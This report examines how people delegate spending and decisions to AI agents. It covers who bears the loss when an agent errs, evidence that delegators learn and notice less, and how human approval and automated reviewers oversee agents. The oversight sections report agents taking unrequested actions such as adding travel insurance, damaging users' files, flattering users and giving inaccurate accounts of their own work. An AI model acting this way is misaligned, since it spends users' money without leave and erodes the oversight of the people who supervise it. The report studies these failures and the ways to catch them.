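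Insurance could cover the losses that remain after everyone has taken sensible precautions. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 trips a year, each with a 1% chance of a $2,000 mistake. It expects to pay out $200,000. If the mistakes are independent, the actual total will typically be within about $20,000 of that, so the insurer can charge each family $20 plus its costs. Suppose instead that every family uses the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes it book every trip wrongly. The average payout is still $200,000 a year, but a bad year costs $20 million. The insurer would need much more money in reserve and would charge for it. Clear rules on liability would let insurers price the risk, as Wagman argues, but insurers would also need to know how many of their customers depend on the same model.

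The Mondaq article suggests that the parties should agree in advance on who bears the loss. This is sensible between a manufacturer and a large supplier, but a consumer who can only accept the terms as written is likely to bear the loss.

### Testing the cheapest-avoider rule on the holiday

Wagman prefers to ask which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1960s and 1970s. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

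Suppose the flights cost $2,000 and the agent has a 1% chance of booking the wrong date, so the expected loss is $20 per trip. The provider could have a second program compare the booking with the user's message for one cent. The parent could spend 20 seconds checking the dates on the approval screen, which costs 20 cents if the parent's time is worth $36 an hour. Either check would catch nine errors in ten. The provider is the cheapest avoider, so the rule makes it liable for the whole $2,000.

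But if the provider bears the whole loss, the parent has no financial reason to look. After the provider's check, the expected loss is still $2 per trip, and a glance by the parent would cut that by $1.80 at a cost of 20 cents, so it is better if both check. The parent would have enough reason to look if they bore about the first $222 of a mistake, because the glance prevents a mistake in 0.09% of trips and 0.09% of $222 is 20 cents. A $50 share, like the limit for card fraud, would be too small. This calculation assumes that parents know the error rate and respond to it, and many probably would not. It also assumes that they gave the agent the right dates. If the parent typed the wrong weekend, only someone in the family could have prevented the loss.

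The hotel is more difficult. The provider could ask how far from the beach the family is willing to stay, and the parent could answer in ten seconds. Fifty such questions would take the parent more than eight minutes, or about $5 worth of time. The provider has seen many trips and should know which complaints are common, so it makes sense for the provider to pay when it fails to ask an obvious question. The family is better placed to mention an unusual requirement, such as a room far from a lift, though somebody would still have to decide which requirements are obvious.

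The airline is probably the cheapest avoider of the loss over the bags. Its agent proposed removing them from the fare and could have said so clearly in the counteroffer for almost nothing. The family's agent could also have compared the old fare with the new one, but its provider would have had to anticipate every way a seller might change an offer.

The rule therefore places losses from a single holiday on different parties, and the investigation needed to identify them could easily cost more than the fee for two checked bags. It is also unclear who would investigate, since the provider holds the agent's record, the airline holds the record of the negotiation, and the family knows what it meant. The rule would be more useful for writing standard rules in advance than for deciding each dispute.

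Until October 2015, banks usually bore the cost when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. The card networks then moved that cost to the merchant if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read it. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply in the shops that bought them, although thieves also turned to online purchases, where a chip gives no protection.

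It is harder to check whether an agent used good judgement than whether a terminal can read a chip, so a similar rule for agents would have to depend on conduct that leaves a clear record. For example, a provider might bear the loss if its agent bought something nonrefundable without asking, and a merchant might bear it if its agent changed the terms without marking the change. The hotel case would remain a matter of judgement, and the user would probably still bear some losses of that kind.

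The chip rule moved losses between banks and merchants, while federal law already protected cardholders from most of the cost of fraud. Users of AI agents have no comparable protection against bad decisions. Wagman observes that the AI, payment and commerce companies now writing the technical standards would each prefer the loss to fall on someone else. Consumers have little part in writing those standards, so any protection for them would probably have to come from legislators, regulators or the courts.

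## Do people understand less about what they have delegated?

People who delegate a task usually end up knowing less about it than if they had done it themselves. The evidence is clearest that they stop noticing what the task costs or never learn how to do it. There is less evidence that they forget skills they already had.

Suppose the family with the $5,000 holiday lets an agent book its trips for ten years. The parents may stop noticing that fares have risen, because they only glance at the total. They may also forget how to compare fares. Their daughter, who was eight when the family started using the agent, may never learn how. All of them would find it harder to explain or fix a booking, but they would need different help. A clearly displayed price might be enough for a parent who has stopped looking, but a parent who has forgotten how to compare fares needs practice, and the daughter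 has to learn from the beginning.

Researchers also need a different test for each loss. Attention can lapse in a month and return in a minute, whereas a skill that took years to learn should take longer to fade. People who never learned a skill have no earlier ability to measure against, so it makes sense to compare them with people who did the task. Good work done with an AI's help is weak evidence of whether a person has the skill. Yan and Gašević (2026) argue in *Agentivism*, a theory of learning with AI, that people have learned something only if they can later explain it, adapt it or use it with less help.

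### Paying without looking

In May 2007, interviewers asked 214 drivers at an antiques fair in Massachusetts how much they had just paid in tolls. About a third had used an electronic tag, which charges the driver's account as the car passes, and the rest had paid cash. Finkelstein reports in *E-ZTax* (2009) that 62% of the tag users said they didn't know and guessed only when pressed, compared with 2% of the cash payers. When they did guess, 85% of the tag users were wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers. The tag users were richer and more likely to pay tolls on their way to work, but allowing for such differences barely changed the results.

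The tag users did not think tolls were low. Those who guessed wrong were $1.33 too high on average, when the typical toll was about $1.15. What they had lost was the connection between the toll they imagined and the real one, which Finkelstein describes with a simple equation:

perceived toll = a + b × actual toll

For a fully attentive driver, a is 0 and b is 1. Paying less attention makes b smaller. If a is $1.50 and b is 0.5, the driver thinks a $1 toll is $2. If the toll then rises 40%, to $1.40, the driver thinks it has risen 10%, to $2.20.

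Finkelstein tested whether tolls rose as a result by comparing the toll histories of 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels before and after each introduced electronic payment. Electronic payments took about 14 years to reach their usual level of 60%. By then, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. Traffic also responded less to toll increases, and the timing of increases depended less on local elections, which suggests that raising tolls had become less risky for politicians.

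Drivers might instead have accepted higher tolls because paying had become less of a nuisance. Finkelstein tested this with 40 bridges and tunnels that switched from collecting tolls in both directions to charging for the round trip in one direction. This halved the number of stops, but the round-trip toll rose by a statistically insignificant 4.1%. Electronic payment, by comparison, raised tolls on bridges and tunnels by about 36%.

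Automatic bill payment has a similar effect on electricity use. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, found that it increased consumption by 4.0% in homes and by up to 8.1% in businesses. Poorer customers who joined a scheme that spread their costs evenly over the year used 6.7% more. The data came from one South Carolina utility and included more than 14 million monthly household records from 1994 to 2010 (Duke University, *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, 2015).

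Sexton compared the change in consumption among customers who enrolled with the change among those who did not. For example, if the first group went from 1,000 to 1,060 units and the second from 1,000 to 1,020, the estimated effect would be 40 units, or 4%. This removes the effect of a hot summer, which affects both groups. It doesn't remove the effect of anything that makes a household both enrol and use more power, such as a new baby, so some of the 4% may have other causes.

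The effect of information can depend on when people receive it. In *Inform me when it matters*, Singhal (2024) studied German apartment buildings where households get one heating bill a year, in a month that varies from building to building. From 2008 to 2018, buildings billed in summer used 7.5% more energy for heating than those billed in the heating season. Both groups received the same kind of bill equally often, so the timing probably made the difference. Singhal estimates that a bill affects behaviour for up to four months. An annual spending report that an agent sends in January might similarly have little effect when a family books its holiday in June.

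Toll tags and automatic payments make payments without deciding anything, so they are closed delegation at most. The driver still chooses the road, and the household still chooses when to run the heating. An AI agent may also choose the seller, and its user may then see neither the price nor the alternatives. ChatGPT Wallet, however, shows the total and asks for approval, which a toll tag does not. Sexton suggested a similar step for electricity, with customers having to click on a message each month before the payment goes through. If OpenAI lets users approve whole categories of purchases in advance, they will no longer be prompted to look at each purchase before paying.

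People who delegate only part of a task may even look more often, as the Indian investors with the automated portfolio tool did. But those investors still decided whether to make each trade, and they could see their own gains and losses.

### Partners who never learn the finances

Couples provide the best evidence on what happens when one person hands real economic decisions to another for years. Ward and Lynch (2017), in *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, found that early in a relationship, the partner who knows more about money often isn't the one who takes charge of it. The choice depends more on what else each partner already does, so one might take on the bills because the other cooks.

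Among people in long-term relationships, those with more responsibility for the finances knew more about finance the longer they had been with their partner, while those with little responsibility did not. In another study, people with more responsibility learned more from new financial information. The gap in knowledge was also associated with differences in how well people made financial decisions and how they searched for information.

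Next Avenue reports that the researchers interviewed about 275 people who were married, engaged or living together. The researchers compared different people in short and long relationships, so the results can't show directly how any one person changed. In a further study, Ward and Lynch found that the pattern could not come from couples swapping roles or from the kinds of couples who stay together.

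The partners who delegated did not gain the knowledge that the other partners gained, but they did not lose knowledge over time either, so this is better evidence of never learning than of deskilling. A study that tested only the delegating partners, ten years apart, might have found no problem.

Whether people who delegate can catch up later matters more. Hsu (2015), in *Aging and Strategic Learning*, studied 224 mostly older American couples in which both partners had answered 24 questions about subjects such as compound interest, inflation and the stock market. Only 16% of the wives said they were the one who knew most about the family's finances. But wives usually outlive their husbands, and the gap in scores was smaller among wives closer to their expected widowhood, by about 0.04 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores vary) for each year. At that rate, 80% of the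 wives would catch up with their husbands by their expected widowhood.

Hsu explains this with a model of when learning is worthwhile. A wife who leaves the finances to her husband gets no benefit from knowing about them until he dies. If she learns too early, she has to wait for the benefit and will have forgotten some of it, or the rules will have changed. If D − t is the number of years until she needs the knowledge, learning it now is worth this fraction of what it would be worth at the moment of need:

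[β(1 − δ)]^(D − t)

Here β is how much she values a benefit next year compared with one today, and δ is the share of her knowledge that fades or goes out of date each year. With Hsu's values of 0.97 and 0.03, something she learns 30 years early is worth about 16% as much as if she learned it just in time, and something she learns ten years early is worth 54% as much. So putting off learning can be sensible, provided she begins before the need arrives.

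Hsu compared couples of different ages at one time, so the older wives might always have known more, but a separate survey that followed people over time also found that women gained financial knowledge. The gap could also have narrowed because the husbands' minds were declining, but Hsu still found the pattern after controlling for several tests of memory and reasoning. Catching up with a husband may still not be enough, since many older men also know little about finance.

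These wives' experience suggests that people can make up for years of delegation when they have a reason to. But the wives also knew roughly when they would need the knowledge, and users of an AI agent may not. By the same formula, if someone knows they will have to take over in exactly 20 years, learning today is worth about 30% of its full value. If there is instead a 5% chance each year that the agent's provider will close or start making bad choices, the average wait is still 20 years, but learning today is worth about 44%, because the need may come soon. A user without a date to prepare for should therefore learn earlier than Hsu's wives did, but has less to remind them to do it.

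Ward sees this as a problem for couples too. He told the McCombs School of Business that it is hard to get people to admit they may not be able to rely on someone forever.

### What AI does to skill and learning

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the fear that automation erodes skill to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves human operators least prepared when they are most needed. Researchers have begun to test how AI affects people's abilities, but participants in the four studies below did not delegate any spending or investing.

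The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

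The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. For example, the centres carried out more examinations in the second period, and tiredness could explain some of the fall.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may have become used to the machine pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. If the problem is attention, a reminder might be enough to restore their performance, while real deskilling would take practice to repair. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

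The evidence from doctors also applies only loosely to shopping. The doctors used their skill every day, and the AI advised them while they did the whole examination themselves. Most people choose a home insurance policy once a year and were never very good at it, so they have less skill to lose. A professional buyer who negotiates with suppliers every day and then hands that work to an agent is a closer match to the doctors.

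Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), tested how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant saved only about two minutes on the tasks, which was not statistically significant.

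How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write the code or fix their errors generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then asked how the code worked, scored 65% or more. But each group had only a few people, and the more curious programmers may have learned more with any tool.

This experiment is probably the closest of the four to delegating a decision, since some participants handed over nearly the whole task. Someone who asks an agent to build an investment portfolio may likewise learn less about bonds than someone who builds one with an agent's explanations. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show what either group would have known a year later. The comparison with investing is also imperfect because programmers expect to need the library again, while many investors would be happy never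 to build another portfolio.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar difference among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor, based on the same model, that gave hints written with their teachers' help and withheld the answers. A third group had only their books and notes.

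The ordinary chatbot raised students' marks in practice by 48%, and the tutor, which withheld the answers, raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used neither tool, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. Withholding the answers prevented most of the harm, but the large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

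Most people use an agent to avoid doing a task, so one that withheld the answer would make a poor delegate. Schools also exist to teach, whereas a family booking a holiday mainly wants a holiday. When people delegate, better results are weak evidence that they understand more. Someone whose investments have done well since an agent took over may know no more about investing than before.

### Not knowing that one does not know

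People will learn what they have missed only if they realise that they have missed it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes this harder to realise. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so its advice was seldom worth following.

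The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer. The first two experiments had no money at stake. Each of the other three also had a version without money at stake, which the table leaves out.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Money at stake, with a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
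| Money at stake, with AI advice shown automatically | 39% | 7% |

In the first experiment with money at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the questions. Their average confidence was 73.5, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, who were right 33% of the time.

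Money made people more careful. They asked for less advice when they could lose money, and when reminders made the stakes obvious, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% among those with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no significant evidence that it did. People might be even more careful with more than ten cents at stake.

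The experiments can't show whether AI makes people worse off overall, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. Newer models they checked often answered all but the hardest questions correctly, and with a reliable model it would be sensible to decline fewer questions. The experiments were also too short for anyone's skills to fade. But the participants lost their sense of when they were guessing. A user in the same position could feel well informed about a pension because the agent described it fluently, and would then see no reason to ask a second adviser or read the terms. Hsu's wives, by contrast, had reason to suspect that they had something to learn.

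### When it makes sense to know less

Delegators may make up for knowing less about one subject by learning more about another. Economists have long argued that members of a household can do better by specialising. Hsu cites surveys in which 60% to 80% of American women were the main decision-makers about their families' health care. A wife who knows little about investments may know a lot about hospitals and health insurance, and the couple together may know more than if both had learned a little of everything. Delegating to an agent could also free time for learning. None of the four AI studies measured what people learned with the time they saved, so the studies may overstate the overall loss of knowledge.

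People can also learn from an AI's advice. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour because of it. When the system broke down, workers who had used it for some time still handled conversations faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned what a good reply looked like. But they read each suggestion and chose what to send, so they had many chances to learn. A shopper has hardly any chance to learn from an agent that reports only that it has bought the headphones.

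Some knowledge isn't worth the trouble of keeping. Sexton said many people may not find it worth their time to follow electricity prices, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a household spends $1,500 a year on electricity and uses 4% more, or $60 worth, because it doesn't look at its bills. If a 1% fall in price makes people use 0.2% more, the household is behaving as if the price were 20% lower than it is. The extra electricity is then worth between 80% and 100% of its price to the household, or 90% on average, so the household loses about $6 a year. Reading twelve bills for two minutes each would take 24 minutes, which is worth $14.40 if the household values its time at $36 an hour.

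This household is right not to look, unless it worries about pollution from the extra electricity. The tolls are a harder case, because they rose when drivers stopped noticing them. One driver who starts paying attention again still pays the higher toll. A person can therefore sensibly ignore a price and still be worse off because many others have ignored it too.

### What a delegator still needs to know

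A good delegator needs to know enough to set the goal, recognise a bad result and change delegates, but doesn't have to be able to do the whole task. Hsu makes this point about a widow who plans to hand her money to a professional or a relative. She still has to choose someone trustworthy and notice if they are cheating her. If she realises that she knows too little but trusts nobody, she may keep everything in cash and miss out on what she could have earned.

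To set the goal for a holiday, a family has to know what it enjoys and what it would give up to get it. Knowing how to book a flight is little help with this. Delegation can also weaken the family's knowledge of its own preferences. For example, parents who have not seen a map of a resort for ten years may no longer think to mention the beach to the agent.

How much someone needs to know to recognise a bad result depends on whether it becomes obvious without investigation. The family will soon find out that the hotel is forty minutes from the sea, but a bad investment can look fine for decades. Suppose an agent puts $100,000 into a fund that earns 5% a year before fees and charges 1.1%, when a nearly identical fund charges 0.1%. After 30 years the investor has about $315,000 instead of $420,000. To prevent this, the investor needs to know that fees matter and where to find them, which takes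 a few minutes to learn. They don't need to know how to choose shares.

To switch agents, people need to know that an alternative exists, what their current agent has committed them to and how to cancel those commitments. A family that has left its subscriptions, loyalty accounts and travel preferences with one provider may find switching harder than comparing fares. It could keep a list of recurring payments and occasionally book a trip another way, which would also remind the parents what flights normally cost.

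For some tasks, however, recognising a bad result takes nearly the same knowledge as doing the work. Only a fairly good programmer, for example, can see that a piece of code will fail under heavy use. The programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind the others on the questions about errors, which they would need to understand to check the AI's work. A company that lets an agent negotiate its supply contracts may have the same difficulty, because a new manager who has never negotiated one could read the whole contract and not know which clause was unusual.

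## Can people supervise an agent whose work they no longer follow?

People can catch some of an agent's mistakes, but they get worse at it when the agent often asks for approval, is usually right and does work they have stopped doing themselves. Eventually they approve nearly everything. Most of those approvals may be sensible, but someone who has lost the habit of checking will probably miss the rare expensive mistake.

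### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a machine ran the process and a human operator had to watch it and take over if it failed. She argued that as machines became more advanced, the operator's contribution could matter more, but the operator had less chance to prepare for it.

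An operator who has only watched a process for years may have lost the skill to control it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshot the target. An out-of-practice operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. By the time the operator takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

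Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need human help, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

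Her argument applies only partly to shopping. A plant operator may have seconds to act, and stopping the process may be dangerous, whereas a family can leave a booking page open overnight or decide not to buy. A trading firm that has to take over from an agent while prices are falling is in a position much closer to the plant operator's. Bainbridge also noted that many operators of her time had learned to do the work by hand before it was automated, and that later generations would not have. The daughter in the last section is like those later operators, because she never learned to compare fares.

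### From control rooms to AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an AI agent is harder still, because the user is also trying to get something done, the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and its own account of what it did may be wrong. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision needs.

Experiments have found that people accept wrong suggestions from machines, and in interviews, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The experiments on skill in the last section give some support to the claim that people lose ability. An early study also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is weaker evidence because writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. None of these studies tested people before and after months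 of overseeing an agent, so the claim that overseeing makes people worse at it is an inference.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve any plan that is short and confident, training could produce more such plans, and users would become even less careful. Each step is plausible, but this is a prediction rather than a finding about any particular product.

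One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This reply is convincing when the agent is carrying out a forty-step plan, but less so for a single purchase, because judging a pair of headphones on an approval screen is not much harder than judging a search result.

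### Why approval becomes routine

Even a user with perfect attention can have a good reason to stop checking. Suppose a wrong purchase costs $60, and a careful check takes 50 seconds, or $0.50 of attention if the user's time is worth $36 an hour. Before subtracting that cost, the check is worth:

error rate × share of errors the user catches × $60

| Agent's error rate | User catches every error | Hurried user catches 30% |
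|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.20 | $0.36 |
| 0.5% | $0.30 | $0.09 |

When the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, a check that catches every error saves an average of $1.20 per purchase and costs $0.50. A hurried reviewer who catches only 30% of errors saves $0.36, so checking loses money unless hurrying also brings the cost below that. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, even a perfect check loses $0.20 per purchase. At $0.50 per check, perfect checking saves money only if the agent gets more than about one purchase in 120 wrong.

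Someone who stops checking an agent because it has improved is not necessarily lazy. The better agent's mistakes cost $0.30 per purchase without supervision, while perfect supervision of the worse agent costs $0.50 in attention.

But these figures leave out rare large losses. Suppose one purchase in 2,000 is a $3,000 mistake, such as nonrefundable flights for the wrong month. This adds $1.50 to the average loss per purchase, so a perfect check of the better agent's work is worth $1.80. Yet about 78% of users will see no such mistake in their first 500 purchases, and they could easily conclude that checking wastes time.

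The figures also leave out any skill that checking maintains. Suppose a user who keeps checking would catch 90% of the $3,000 mistakes and one who is out of practice would catch 30%. The difference is worth $0.90 per purchase, which is more than the check costs. But checking may not be enough to maintain the skill, because Bainbridge thought people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results.

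### What people do when an agent asks

Programmers have the most experience of approving an agent's actions, because coding agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the requests defeat the purpose of saving time "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

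The volunteers were describing their own behavior, and some may not have wanted to admit to carelessness. They still paid some attention, since 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because an agent that makes sensible requests should usually get approval.

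*Habituation at the Gate* used records of 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of agent-written code over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But developers updated the agents during 2025, and if the agents' code improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

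In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people more like ordinary shoppers. The participants, 113 Americans from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

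Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, an AI reviewer let routine actions through and referred ten to each participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent then asked about.

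Fatigue probably explains little of this, because the session took only about 11 minutes. The first group spent an average of eight seconds on each decision, and no real money was at stake. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, which makes its comparison with the others less reliable. Still, the results show that users may approve an action nobody requested even when another program has flagged it.

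Part of the problem is that approval requests can leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effects clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be in the action itself. A hotel booking for 12 June looks fine on an approval screen unless the user remembers that the flight lands on the 13th.

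Some users respond by watching most of what an agent does. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" an agent in this way and says the work takes several times longer than doing it alone. Others may not remember what they should be watching for. Only 36 of the 73 experienced users in the survey could describe a specific failure from memory. Of the 16 who were later asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, though nobody in the survey had mentioned this behaviour unprompted.

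### Laws that require human oversight

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look safer than they are. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, appoint someone to review its decisions and then blame that person for the algorithm's mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm was justified and that the proposed oversight would work. His criticism applies equally to the landlord's clerk who has nine seconds to approve each rent and may become a moral crumple zone.

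The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

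These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The high-risk list includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary shopping. The Act should therefore give some support to a clerk who reviews a bank's automated loan decisions, but it will not help a family supervising an AI agent that books their travel.

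Article 14 goes further than many of the policies Green criticised because it requires effective oversight, not just a person's approval. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether clerks catch errors. Regulators could ask for evidence of this, such as results from a test in which clerks review loan decisions that include known mistakes.

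### Ways to keep a supervisor competent

The simplest remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment protocol that tests each action against eight rules, including a spending limit, a list of approved addresses and a review of first payments. It lets routine payments through automatically and sends unusual ones to the user. Important changes, such as raising the spending limit, require a fingerprint or similar check.

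If a filter like this referred 90% of bad purchases and 5% of good ones to the user, and 0.5% of all purchases were bad, the user would see about 54 of every 1,000. About 8% of those would be bad. Checking the 54 carefully would cost $27 and save up to $270, while checking all 1,000 would cost $500 and save at most $300. Wang presents the protocol's effectiveness as a hypothesis to test, so a real filter may not do this well. Yan's participants also approved slightly more actions they hadn't asked for when a filter reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to ten.

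A filter also misses mistakes that look ordinary. An agent that overpays by 2% every time might never break a rule about unusual payments. Random spot checks could reveal the overpayment if the user compared prices elsewhere. Carefully checking one purchase in ten costs an average of $0.05 per purchase. But if the agent makes occasional $60 mistakes, an average of nine will get through before the user catches the first, costing $540. Checking after the purchase is also too late if the agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket.

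Companies could also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could be a reason for a break or retraining. Planted errors might also keep reviewers looking by making mistakes less rare. A 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gives this idea some support. People looking for tools among other objects on a screen missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

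Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A company can avoid some of this distrust by telling reviewers that it plants errors in the review queue and never sends them to a seller. Each planted error still takes time to review, and if managers use the results to judge staff, reviewers may reject good purchases to be safe.

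Another remedy is to make users decide before they see the agent's choice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs on choices about meals. Participants who had to choose first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others.

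Deciding first leaves little to delegate, because a family that has chosen its own hotel has already done most of the work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. The family could instead write down what it expects to pay and how far from the beach it would stay. That takes a minute and gives the parents something to compare the agent's choice with, though Buçinca and colleagues did not test it.

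Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge thought mental skills such as diagnosing faults needed practice too, and comparing fares or contracts is more like those skills than like flying by hand. To stay in practice, a family could book one trip a year itself, which would take an evening. A purchasing department could negotiate one contract in 20 without its agent, but this would take staff time and might lead to worse terms.

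Readable records of an agent's reasons could help people supervise work they no longer do themselves. Lumbroso proposes having the agent record, for every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. For example, it might record that it chose an inland hotel because the one on the beach cost $40 more a night, and that it would have chosen the beach hotel if the difference had been $20. Someone could then change the price and check whether the agent's choice matches the record.

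Lumbroso supports the idea with illustrative cases, mostly from the author's own projects, rather than a controlled trial. Records can also be false, and a convincing explanation can make people accept a bad choice. If reading a record takes 50 seconds, that is as long as the careful check in the earlier example, so records would be most useful for the few purchases that a filter or spot check had already selected.

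### Would a second machine do better?

If people supervise this poorly, it may be better to have another program check the agent's work. A program doesn't get tired, and the one-cent date check in the section on liability would catch nine errors in ten. If it worked as well on every kind of mistake, it would save $0.27 per purchase at a 0.5% error rate, and a human check could then save at most another $0.03. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who then let nearly half of them through.

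But the same reviewer also referred three of the task's 11 required actions for approval. If it had blocked them instead, the agent could not have finished the job. Yan separately tested a program that sorted an agent's tools by their possible consequences so that users' rules could apply to them. When Yan simulated rules prohibiting each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A second agent may also share the first one's weaknesses, as Claudius's supervisor did.

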